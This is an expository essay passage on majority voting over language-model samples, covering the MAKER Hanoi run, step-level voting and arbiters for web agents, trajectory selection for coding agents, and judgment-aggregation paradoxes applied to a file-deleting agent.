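To find the probability that the correct answer wins, suppose that each sample gives the correct answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins contains some number *w* of wrong votes and *w* + *k* correct ones, so it has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote turns it into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the correct answer is also $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely to win overall. One side or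 the other wins eventually, so the two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

$$P_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, the first vote decides and the formula reduces to *p*. A task of *s* steps succeeds only if every vote does, so its probability of success is

$$P_{\text{task}}=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that gets 90 per cent of moves right, the results are:

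| Required lead *k* | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 59,000 | almost zero | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1 in 531,000 | 14% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 80% | 8.8 |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% | 10.0 |
| 9 | 1 in 387 million | 99.7% | 11.3 |

Raising *k* by one multiplies the odds in favour of the correct move by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 here. A task nine times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to be about as reliable. *k* has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of samples grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

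The rule needs fewer samples than an ordinary majority vote because it takes few votes on easy moves. Requiring a lead of seven takes 8.8 samples per move on average, while an ordinary vote would need 25 at every move to match it. The ordinary vote could use fewer by stopping once the remaining samples can't change the winner. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove that this never changes the result, and in their tests it saved 28 to 30 per cent of the calls in votes of 16. In the Hanoi example it would reduce the average from 25 samples per move to about 14.

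Splitting the task into single moves matters as much as the voting. If each sample covered ten moves, all ten would be right only 35 per cent of the time at *p* = 0.9, and samples would count as agreeing only if all ten moves matched. By the developers' cost formula, for a 95 per cent chance of getting the whole task right, working in blocks of ten moves would cost more than twice as much as working in single moves, and blocks of fifty about 130 times as much.

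All these figures assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Li and Li prove for votes of a fixed size that merging several wrong answers into one can never help the correct answer. In one of their examples, 30 per cent of samples are correct, 60 per cent are wrong and the rest give no answer. A vote of 16 samples picks the correct answer 7.4 per cent of the time if the wrong samples all agree, and 88.7 per cent of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 answers. The same holds for MAKER's rule, because a single wrong answer can lead the correct one by *k* votes only if the wrong answers combined do too, and once the correct answer is *k* votes ahead of the wrong answers combined, it is at least *k* ahead of each.

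The formula also makes two riskier assumptions, that samples are independent and that *p* is the same for every move. As with the maths questions, if the model usually makes a particular mistake, extra votes only make that mistake more likely to win, and here one mistake is enough to fail the task. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that when votes share causes of error, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below the share of cases in which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, however many votes there are. To get a million moves right, that share has to be almost zero.

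### The full run

The developers first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. Small models without a reasoning mode did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole puzzle. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the developers chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one that hosted the open model. They estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models.

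The model gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of only three votes for a 95 per cent chance of completing the puzzle. According to the formula, three is the smallest sufficient lead when the error rate per move is between about 0.02 and 0.36 per cent, far below the 10 per cent in the table. Three votes on each of the 1,048,575 moves still come to more than 3.1 million samples.

MAKER made every move correctly. Most votes ended 3–0, so almost all the cost came from the first three rounds. A simpler rule, where the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) sensibly describes the result as "zero observed errors", since one perfect run doesn't establish a success rate of 95 per cent. A system that succeeded half the time would produce such a run half the time.

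The run also showed that some moves were much harder for the model than others. Before the run, gpt-4.1-mini had answered the same 10,000 random moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. Those moves were only about 1 per cent of the puzzle, so the whole puzzle could still have contained up to about 300 that it would get wrong twice. If every move had the same error rate, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was well above that when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when the program discarded them.

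Move 10,241 took 18 votes, which would practically never happen at the average error rate. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the developers drew more samples. They found no apparent reason why this move was harder. If the model had favoured a wrong answer there, the run would probably have failed. The developers suggest rewording the prompt between samples, so that a phrasing that confuses the model doesn't affect every vote.

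*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 attempts at tasks by language-model agents, also found that splitting up long tasks helps, and ranks it as the most effective way to make agents more reliable. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses self-consistency on individual arithmetic operations while a model carries out MD5, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. In MD5, as in the Hanoi puzzle, a fixed procedure determines every step and anyone can check the final result.

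Other tasks may need a record of earlier steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that limiting the text available to an agent made its success rate fall faster as tasks got longer. MAKER could leave out the history because its strategy requires only the position of the disks and the previous move. An agent halfway through repairing a program may need to know what it has already tried. Exact matching is also less suitable for such work, since several actions may be acceptable at the same step.

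### A plan written in advance

The prompt already contained the goal, the legal moves and the complete strategy before any voting began. The developers wanted to test only execution, which they define as carrying out a solution, and not insight, which they define as working out how to solve a problem. The strategy was the one models most often suggest when nobody supplies one. Cognizant therefore describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan".

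The plan also explains why a million separate votes produced a coherent series of moves. Every vote estimated the next step of the same plan, so a system that gets each step right will reproduce the whole series. This holds even though the samples at one step had no memory of earlier samples and the voting rule does not compare one move with another. Any incoherence would have come from an error in at least one vote, and more accurate voting would have removed it.

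The developers also tested a version of MAKER without a fixed plan on the multiplication of large numbers. One group of agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and another group voted on the proposals. The system repeated this process on each part, and agents voted on how to combine the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and reached 95 per cent on six-digit ones. Several plans could have been good, but the votes were still epistemic because any plan that led to the wrong product was a bad one.

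The agents did not vote on the goal in either experiment. If the prompt for the Hanoi puzzle had said "anticlockwise" instead of "clockwise", the same strategy would have taken the twenty disks to the middle peg, and MAKER would presumably have carried it out just as reliably. We therefore can't infer from MAKER's success which peg the model would choose for itself, or whether its choices among the three pegs would be transitive. A model with circular preferences, or none, could have made all 1,048,575 moves.

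## Choosing the next click in a web browser

MAKER voted on moves that each had one right answer under a plan written in advance. An agent that operates a web browser usually has no such plan and no single right next action. The agent is a program that repeatedly shows a language model the current page, gets the next action from it, and carries that action out. If the task is to find the cheapest blue kettle in an online shop, the model could get there by searching for "blue kettle", opening the kitchen category, or sorting the kettles already on the page by price.

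In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested voting at every step of such tasks. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At each step, the model read a simplified copy of the page's code and its own earlier actions, with the reasoning behind them. It then proposed one of eight actions: click, type, hover, scroll, choose from a drop-down menu, search, go back, or stop with an answer. The program sampled *N* proposals, grouped the equivalent ones and carried out the action with the most votes.

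They used two main sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165, and a program checks each result, for example by looking for an entry in the website's database. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. These take longer, 17.4 steps on average compared with 8 to 12, and another language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The success rates were:

| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
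|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, the agent solved about seven more tasks with ten samples per step than with one. Going from ten samples to twenty doubled the computation but barely changed the number of tasks solved. These figures are averages of three runs but are still noisy, since the paper reports the success rate with twenty samples as 43.0 per cent in one place and 43.8 per cent in an appendix. On GoBrowse, a set of 341 easier tasks, the success rate was 86.9 per cent with one sample, 88.0 per cent with ten and 87.8 per cent with twenty.

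The fall on Online-Mind2Web is more surprising, but the evidence for it is weaker because the researchers ran each setting only once. Still, success fell with every increase in *N*. If one sample and twenty were equally good, a gap as large as 7.5 points would appear by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The paper also doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people on these tasks. If the judge made the same mistakes in every setting, that would only make a real fall look smaller, but if it was more lenient towards some settings, that could also create a false one.

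### Votes split among acceptable actions

Lee and colleagues suggest that votes split among actions with the same meaning but different wording. For example, one sample might stop with the answer "N/A" and another with "Not found". This is a conjecture, and one reason to doubt it is that the program had already grouped such actions before it counted the votes. On GoBrowse, this grouping raised success from 83.3 to 84.5 per cent with eight samples per step, and from 81.8 to 82.1 per cent with sixteen. Unless the grouping worked much worse on Online-Mind2Web, differences in wording probably explain little of the fall there.

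Votes can still split among acceptable actions, because the grouping merged only actions of the same type on the same part of the page. Clicking a product's picture and clicking its name count as two actions, even though they usually open the same page. Searching for kettles and opening the kitchen category lead to different pages, but both may be fine.

Suppose that 40 per cent of samples choose a bad action, and the other 60 per cent are split equally among three good ones. A single sample is good 60 per cent of the time, but a vote of 100 samples chooses a good action only about 1 per cent of the time, because the bad action gets 40 votes on average and each good one gets 20. In the maths tests, the correct answer was helped by mistakes being scattered, whereas here the good actions split the vote and lose to a common mistake. Counting the good actions together would solve the problem,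 but the program would first have to identify them.

Splitting of this kind could explain why extra votes did harm on Online-Mind2Web, though Lee and colleagues did not measure how often it happened. Another possible explanation is that a large vote removes most of the variation between attempts. An agent that draws one sample per step may try something different the next time and escape a dead end by chance. With a large vote, the agent may keep repeating the model's most common mistake.

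### An arbiter for contested steps

Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the vote with an arbiter. This is a further call to the same model, with a prompt that contains the task, the page, the previous actions and one candidate from each group. The arbiter picks the candidate that seems most likely to advance the task. The researchers then tried several arbiter calls per step, with a majority vote among their choices. With five candidates per step, the results were:

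| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among the candidates | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 1 arbiter | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| 10 arbiters | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| 20 arbiters | 42.0% | 29.3% |

The arbiter helped most where voting had done worst. This fits the idea that good candidates were present but had split the vote, since an arbiter can choose a good action that only one sample proposed. But it can also override a correct majority. In one task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop, and the category was further down the page. Nine of ten samples proposed scrolling down, but the arbiter chose to open "Pantry Staples", and the attempt failed. When the agent followed the vote, it completed the task.

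Two numbers describe how divided the samples are. If *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that propose action *a*, the entropy of the vote is

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

It is zero when all samples agree and rises as votes spread over more actions. The margin, Δ, is the share of the leading action minus that of the runner-up. The two usually move in opposite directions, but they can disagree about which of two votes is more doubtful:

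| Split of ten votes | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9–1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 5–5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4–3–2–1 | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| 5–1–1–1–1–1 | 1.50 | 0.4 |

By entropy the last vote is the most doubtful, while by margin the 5–5 tie is.

Failed attempts had higher entropy and lower margins than successful ones. Both measures also helped predict whether an arbiter would be useful. When the average entropy of an attempt was below 0.3, the arbiter did 4.4 points worse than the vote. At higher levels it did 4 to 6 points better. Attempts in which the arbiter never overrode a vote with a margin above 0.7 succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.0 per cent for the rest. This gap may exaggerate the harm from overriding, because long attempts offer more chances for an override and may also be the ones that were already going badly.

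The researchers' own method, CATTS, follows the vote when the samples largely agree and otherwise calls the arbiter. Its best results were 47.9 per cent on WebArena-Lite and 32.0 per cent on Online-Mind2Web. On WebArena-Lite it used about 12 per cent fewer tokens than a plain vote among five samples.

The size of the gain is uncertain. These are the best results from a range of thresholds, and averaging over the thresholds reduces the gain on WebArena-Lite to 2.4 points. The results are also probably from single runs, because all 56 CATTS scores in the paper's WebArena-Lite sweep match a whole number of tasks out of 165, and an average of three runs would match one only about a third of the time. The direction of the effect is better supported. With Qwen3.5-122B, a vote of five did no better than one sample, at 34.5 per cent, while CATTS reached 40.6 per cent. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite,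 CATTS scored 44.0 per cent and the vote 42.2 per cent.

Agents that repair programs also take many routine steps and a few doubtful ones. Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, measured the entropy of such an agent's choice of tool. It was low at most steps, such as reading or editing a file, and high at a few. Their system calls a judge only at the high-entropy steps.

Samples can still agree on a mistake, as they sometimes did in maths, and CATTS will then carry it out without calling the arbiter.

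### Two sound plans that fail together

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a set of web tasks that each come with a solution of minimum length, and notes that other valid solutions can be just as short. At a given step, a vote may therefore be choosing among several correct actions rather than estimating a single one.

It still makes sense to ask how good an action is. Let *s* be the agent's situation, *a* a possible action, and π the rule by which the agent will choose all its later actions. The quality of *a* is then

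$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr(\text{the agent completes the task}\mid s,\ a,\ \text{then }\pi)$$

Whether the agent completes the task is a fact, so the vote is still epistemic aggregation. But the quality of an action depends on the page and on π, the policy the agent follows afterwards. Opening the kitchen category is a good first step if the agent will then sort the kettles by price, but a poor one if it will buy the first kettle it sees. A sample may vote for an action as the first step of one plan, and the program may then follow a different plan.

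In a constructed example, a traveller asks an agent to book a return flight and a hotel for a conference in Lyon, which runs from the afternoon of 10 June to the next morning. The traveller can attend by flying out on 9 June and back on 11 June, with a hotel for the same dates, or by doing everything one day later. On the airline's website, the agent chooses the earlier flights in 60 per cent of samples. The hotel's website opens with the later dates already filled in, and the agent accepts them in 70 per cent of samples. The prompt lists the agent's previous clicks but not the flight dates, so its choice of hotel dates doesn't depend on which flights it chose.

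An agent that draws one sample per step makes the four possible bookings with these probabilities:

| | Hotel 9–11 June | Hotel 10–12 June |
|---|---|---|
| **Flights 9 and 11 June** | 18%, works | 42%, fails |
| **Flights 10 and 12 June** | 12%, fails | 28%, works |

Without voting, the AI makes a usable booking 46 per cent of the time. This falls to 29 per cent with a vote of 11 samples at each step, and to 2 per cent with a vote of 101. The votes almost always select the earlier flights and the later hotel, which leaves the traveller without a room on the first night.

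Each vote picked an option that was reasonable on its own, since each option belongs to a sound plan. A court can contradict itself in much the same way when it votes separately on linked questions.

Showing the flight dates to the later samples would probably prevent this failure. Lee and colleagues' agent kept its earlier reasoning, so it should be less prone to such mistakes than the agent in the example. Alternatively, each sample could write a complete itinerary before the first click, and the vote could be over the itineraries. If every itinerary is consistent, the winning one will be too, though which consistent itinerary is better may depend on preferences the traveller never stated.

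Merging plans is riskier than choosing one. Lee and colleagues tested a method in which the model repeatedly wrote new plans by combining several earlier ones. It succeeded on 35.2 per cent of WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 38.8 per cent for an agent that sampled a single action at each step. Lee and colleagues suggest that errors in a plan carry over into every later action. Combining incompatible parts of different plans could cause some of these errors, but the experiment did not test this.

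### Choosing among complete attempts

An agent can also carry out a task several times from the beginning and choose among the finished attempts, which researchers call trajectories. Each attempt runs separately, and no vote combines steps from different attempts.

Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, studied both levels with agents that repair software. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which a repair counts as correct if it passes certain tests. Their agent made four attempts at each problem and considered 16 candidate actions at each step. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many internal parts, and measured agreement between candidates by how similar these routes were.

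Agreement told them more about finished attempts than about single steps. Given one successful and one unsuccessful attempt, the score ranked the successful one higher 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Among candidates for the same step, the score their system used managed 52 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. Those candidates come from the same history and have seen the same evidence, so their agreement adds little. Separate attempts may inspect different files and run different tests before they arrive at similar repairs. (One version of the step score did reach 69 per cent on shorter candidates, so agreement at a single step is not always useless.)

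Two repairs rarely match exactly, so the system can't count identical ones. Instead, it submits the repair that agrees most with the others on average. Across six combinations of model and reasoning effort, this solved 48.2 per cent of problems, compared with 44.9 per cent for a random choice among the same attempts. Comparing the text of the changed lines did about as well, at 48.0 per cent. At least one of the four attempts was correct on 60.9 per cent of problems.

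A smaller test on about 200 problems gives the closest comparison between sampling at each step and choosing at the end. The results for gpt-oss-120b were:

| | Random choice of attempt | Choice by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates per step | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| 1 candidate per step | 53.5% | 55.3% |

With gpt-oss-20b, choosing by agreement among attempts solved 51.0 per cent of problems with one candidate per step, and the full system solved 50.5 per cent with 16 candidates per step. The extra candidates brought no visible gain on these problems, although they required about 16 times as many generated tokens. With so few problems, a real difference of a few points could go unnoticed. The rule for choosing a candidate at each step favoured unfamiliar actions until the agent began to write a repair, so it was not a majority vote. On 80 especially hard problems, this rule did raise the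 share of attempts that produced any repair, from 79 to 94 per cent.

Choosing among whole attempts has worked well for agents that control a desktop computer. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing the best action at each step commits an agent to its current plan, even when an easier route exists. Their system makes ten attempts, uses before-and-after screenshots to write a short account of what each changed, and asks a model to compare the accounts. On 361 tasks from the OSWorld test, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6 to 69.9 per cent.

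The benefit of making ten attempts depended on how the system chose among them. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time. Comparing ten attempts side by side raised this to 60.2 per cent, but scoring each attempt separately and choosing the one with the highest score gave only 50.4 per cent.

A plain majority vote over complete attempts does much less. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that it added at most two points, because an early mistake can send an attempt down the wrong path, and many attempts make the same mistake. Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that making four attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by about half. Majority voting and two methods in which the model judged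 its own attempts each captured only part of this gain.

Better selectors can outperform majority voting. On long web-search tasks, *TRACE* (2026) trained a small model to pick one of the existing attempts, and the model beat majority voting by 3.1 points on average. In a test of only 14 tasks, *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) found that majority voting did best with five attempts and then declined, while a judge with refined instructions did much better with ten attempts than with one.

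The Lyon example shows why the selector matters. Five attempts with one sample per step include at least one usable booking 95 per cent of the time, and a program that compared the dates would find it. But the most common booking has no room for the first night, so a vote over many complete attempts would choose that one.

Software has an advantage here because a program can run tests on every repair. A single agent's testing is not enough. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, agents tested their own repair in 440 of 500 attempts, and 157 of those repairs were still wrong. Their system pools the tests from all attempts, runs them on every candidate repair and discards the repairs that fail too many. Several models then vote on the remaining repairs. Together with the judge at doubtful steps, this raised the success rate of one model, Kimi-K2, from 63.2 to 72.2 per cent.

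Complete attempts also need a safe place to run. A software agent can make each attempt in its own copy of the code, and the desktop tests run on virtual machines. An agent that made ten complete attempts on a live airline website could buy ten tickets. When an agent votes at each step, it carries out only one action at a time, so it can still use this method when its actions cannot be undone. Voting on written plans is also safe, but an agent that hasn't seen the later pages may plan around flights or rooms that don't exist.

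## Three judges deciding a contract case

The traveller to Lyon ended up with flights and a hotel that didn't match because the agent voted on them separately. Separate votes can give conflicting results even when every question has a correct answer and there are no rival plans to mix up.

Suppose a bakery sues a flour mill for supplying a rival. By law, the mill is liable if its contract forbade the sale and it made the sale anyway. Otherwise it is not liable. The first two questions are the premises, and liability is the conclusion. Three judges answer as follows:

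| | Did the contract forbid the sale? | Did the mill make the sale? | Is the mill liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the three majority answers cannot all be right. Judges 1 and 3 form the first majority and judges 1 and 2 the second, so only judge 1 belongs to both. In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar problem to the mathematician Poisson in 1837.

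The same problem can arise without a legal rule. In *Collective Wisdom*, List imagines a panel of experts on air pollution considering three statements: particle pollution in a city exceeds a certain level; if it does, residents have a significantly higher risk of lung disease; and residents have that higher risk. If the experts divide as the judges did, a majority accepts the first two statements but rejects the third, which follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this more general problem the discursive dilemma.

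A judge who applies the law can answer the two premises in four ways, so three judges can answer in 64 ways. Six of these, or 9.4 per cent, produce a contradiction. By comparison, 5.6 per cent of combinations produce a cycle when three friends rank three venues. List (2001) calculates in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that if the four ways are equally likely, the chance of a contradiction approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. Small departures from equal likelihood can instead push it towards certainty or zero. For example, if each voter accepts both premises with probability 26 per cent and neither with probability 24 per cent, the chance of a contradiction is 54 per cent with 1,001 voters and keeps rising as the group grows.

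The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability. But a court usually has to give reasons, and a group may have to answer linked questions at different times. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to vote in September on cuts to other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

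### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could always avoid such contradictions. They assumed that each person's own judgments are in good order, and set these conditions for the rule:

- It must work for every possible combination of such judgments. (Universal domain.)
- It must treat people alike, so that the result stays the same if two people swap all their judgments. (Anonymity.)
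- The group's answer to each question must depend only on the votes on that question, and in the same way for every question. (Systematicity.)
- The group's judgments must be complete, consistent and deductively closed. That is, the group accepts each statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

They proved that no rule meets all these conditions when two or more people judge two independent statements, the combined statement that both are true, and its negation.

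The court's table is enough to prove the theorem for three voters. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of votes for a statement matters, and that the same number has the same effect on every question. One judge accepts that the mill is liable and two accept that it is not, and the group must accept exactly one of the two statements. If two votes are enough for acceptance and one is not, the group accepts both premises but denies liability. If one vote is enough and two are not, a strange rule that the conditions still allow, the group rejects both premises but finds the mill liable. Similar tables exist for groups of any other size.

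The theorem resembles Arrow's, which shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets a similar list of conditions. Two of List and Pettit's conditions are stronger than Arrow's. Anonymity requires the rule to treat all voters equally, while Arrow required only that no voter be a dictator. Systematicity combines a counterpart of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a requirement that the rule treat all questions alike. Later theorems use weaker conditions, and one of them yields Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties as a special case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This works because a ranking is a set of linked judgments such as "the beach is preferable to the garden".

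Arrow's theorem applies when there are three or more options. For judgments, by contrast, the logical connections between the statements matter. Majority voting can produce a contradiction only if some group of three or more statements cannot all be true together, but the rest could be if any one were removed. Two conflicting statements cannot both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one voter, who would have to accept both.

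The court can avoid the contradiction by accepting a statement only when more than two thirds of the judges do, because any three statements it accepts then share at least one supporter. This rule may leave some questions undecided, though. The court could instead take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers settle later ones. If it votes on the two premises first, it finds the mill liable. If it votes on the contract and then on liability, it has to conclude that the mill never made the sale, although two of the three judges believe that it did.

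### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

In a premise-based procedure, a group takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion. The court finds the mill liable under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one. Since the mill either is liable or isn't, we can ask which procedure is right more often.

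Bovens and Rabinowicz answer this in *Democracy and Argument* with Condorcet's jury theorem. In their model, every voter has the same competence on each premise, and being right about one premise makes a voter no more likely to be right about the other. Voters also err independently of one another.

Suppose both premises are true and each voter is right about each with probability 0.7. A voter accepts the conclusion only after accepting both premises, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that each procedure reaches the correct conclusion is then:

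| Voters | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 61% | 49% |
| 11 | 85% | 47% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The vote on the conclusion becomes less accurate only slowly as voters are added, because each voter's chance of accepting the true conclusion, 0.49, is so close to one half. With a competence of 0.6 on each premise, each voter accepts the true conclusion only 36 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 voters on the conclusion is right about 0.2 per cent of the time.

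List proves that when both premises are true and competence lies between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.707), the chance that majorities on the three questions contradict one another approaches 1 as the group grows, while above √0.5 it approaches 0. With *k* premises, the threshold is the *k*th root of one half, which is 0.871 for five premises and 0.933 for ten. A voter who is right about each of ten premises 90 per cent of the time accepts the true conclusion only about 35 per cent of the time.

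Premise voting can do worse when the conclusion is false. Suppose that the contract forbade the sale but the mill never made it. A judge who gets both premises wrong, and so believes that the mill made a sale its contract allowed, still reaches the correct verdict. Voting on the conclusion counts such lucky verdicts, while voting on the premises combines only the opinions that led to them. With a competence of 0.6 on each premise, the chances of a correct conclusion are:

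| | 3 voters, on premises | 3 voters, on conclusion | 101 voters, on premises | 101 voters, on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| One premise true | 77% | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Neither premise true | 88% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Average, if each premise is true half the time | 71% | 73% | 98% | 75% |

Three voters do slightly better on average by voting on the conclusion, but 101 voters do much better by voting on the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz find more generally that voting on the conclusion works better when there are few voters, when they are not very competent, and when the premises are unlikely to both be true.

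That advantage disappears if the group also has to be right about the reasons. If most voters are right about both premises, the majority is right on each premise. But the majority can also be right on each premise when different people make up each majority. Premise voting is therefore always at least as likely as voting on the conclusion to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons. This matters more to a court whose findings guide later cases than to someone who only needs the verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz also point out that some philosophers count a belief as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. On that view, voting on the conclusion may sometimes be the better source of knowledge.

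### Votes that converge on the truth

True statements cannot contradict one another. If a group votes on several linked factual questions and every vote gives the true answer, the answers are therefore consistent. A contradiction requires at least one mistaken vote. If there are *m* votes and each is wrong with probability at most ε, then

$$\Pr(\text{contradiction}) \le m\varepsilon$$

This holds even if mistakes in one vote make mistakes in another more likely. Three votes that are each right 99 per cent of the time contradict one another at most 3 per cent of the time. If larger votes bring ε towards zero, the rate of contradictions also falls towards zero.

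The votes have to converge on the truth for every linked question, including the conclusion. List stresses that competence on the premises does not guarantee this. In the example with a competence of 0.7, adding voters makes the majority almost always right about each premise but almost always wrong about the conclusion, so a contradiction becomes more likely. A competence of 0.8 would solve the problem, because each voter would then accept the true conclusion 64 per cent of the time and all three votes would converge on the truth.

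Many decisions rest on a value as well as a fact. List takes an example from the political theorist Jon Elster, about the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to decide whether the new parliament should have two chambers. In simplified form, three factions of about equal size disagreed about whether to stabilise the regime and whether two chambers would do so:

| | Is it desirable to stabilise the regime? | Would two chambers stabilise it? | Should there be two chambers? |
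|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | no | yes | no |
| Moderates | yes | yes | yes |
| Radicals | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The Assembly voted only on the last question and rejected the second chamber. The middle question is about cause and effect, so better evidence could have changed the answers. The majorities would have been consistent if the radicals had come to believe that two chambers would stabilise the regime, because they would have joined the moderates. They would also have been consistent if everyone had come to believe the opposite, because nobody would have wanted two chambers.

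List notes that, on some accounts, the first question has no true answer apart from what people want. If so, agreement about the facts would have made the Assembly consistent without making its answer to that question correct. The vote would have recorded how many members wanted stability, and a larger assembly would have been no more likely to reach a true answer, because there was none apart from what people wanted.

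### An agent deciding whether to delete a file

List, Pettit, Bovens and Rabinowicz proved theorems about idealised voters and did not test language models. The theorems might apply, for example, to a language model agent that is clearing space on a user's disk and takes separate votes on "the file is unused", "unused files may be deleted" and "delete the file".

Suppose the user has written a rule that allows the agent to delete unused files, and the file really is unused. Both premises and the question of whether the rule permits deletion then have correct answers. If each of 101 samples answers all three questions consistently and is right about each premise with probability 0.7, the majority votes contradict one another about 58 per cent of the time. In those cases, the agent records that the file is unused, that unused files may be deleted, and that it should keep the file. An agent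 that follows only the third vote wastes some space, but if a later step reads only the first two results, it may delete the file.

Deleting a needed file is worse than keeping an unused one, because it may destroy work rather than just waste space. Voting on the conclusion makes wrongful deletion less likely. If the file is in use, the rule is as before, and three samples each have a competence of 0.6, voting on the premises leads to wrongful deletion 23 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for voting on the conclusion. With 101 samples, the figures are about 2 per cent and practically zero.

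The result of premise voting also depends on how finely the program divides the question, a weakness that Bovens and Rabinowicz call instability. A file is in use if the user opens it or another program reads it. Suppose the model answers in 30 per cent of samples that only the user opens the file, in another 30 per cent that only a backup program reads it, and in the rest that neither does. A direct vote is 60 to 40 that the file is in use. Separate votes reject each kind of use by 70 to 30, so the agent concludes that the file is unused and deletes it.

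Each judge gave consistent answers to all three questions, but an agent's program may put each question in a separate prompt. Different samples then answer each question, and no sample has to be consistent across all of them. Perhaps 80 per cent of samples would vote to delete the file because that prompt mentions that the disk is nearly full, even though most samples asked whether the file is in use would answer yes. Requiring more than two thirds on each question no longer prevents contradictions, because that guarantee relied on the same voters answering every question.

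The program could instead ask each sample for all three answers at once, discard any sample that contradicts itself, and return the most common complete set. The winning set is always consistent, and it may be more accurate than a vote on the conclusion. With a competence of 0.7 and two true premises, 49 per cent of samples give the correct set, 21 per cent get only the first premise wrong, 21 per cent get only the second wrong, and 9 per cent get both wrong. The correct set lacks a majority but leads by a wide margin, so by List and Goodin's version of the jury theorem a large vote will almost always return it. This method is not systematic, since a vote on one question can affect the result on another.

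If the user has left no rule, "unused files may be deleted" may express a value judgment, such as whether free space is worth a small risk of regret. Suppose 60 per cent of samples accept it. If all samples agree that the file is unused, the same 60 per cent should vote to delete it, so the results will be consistent. As with the party venue, more samples would only make that outcome more predictable.

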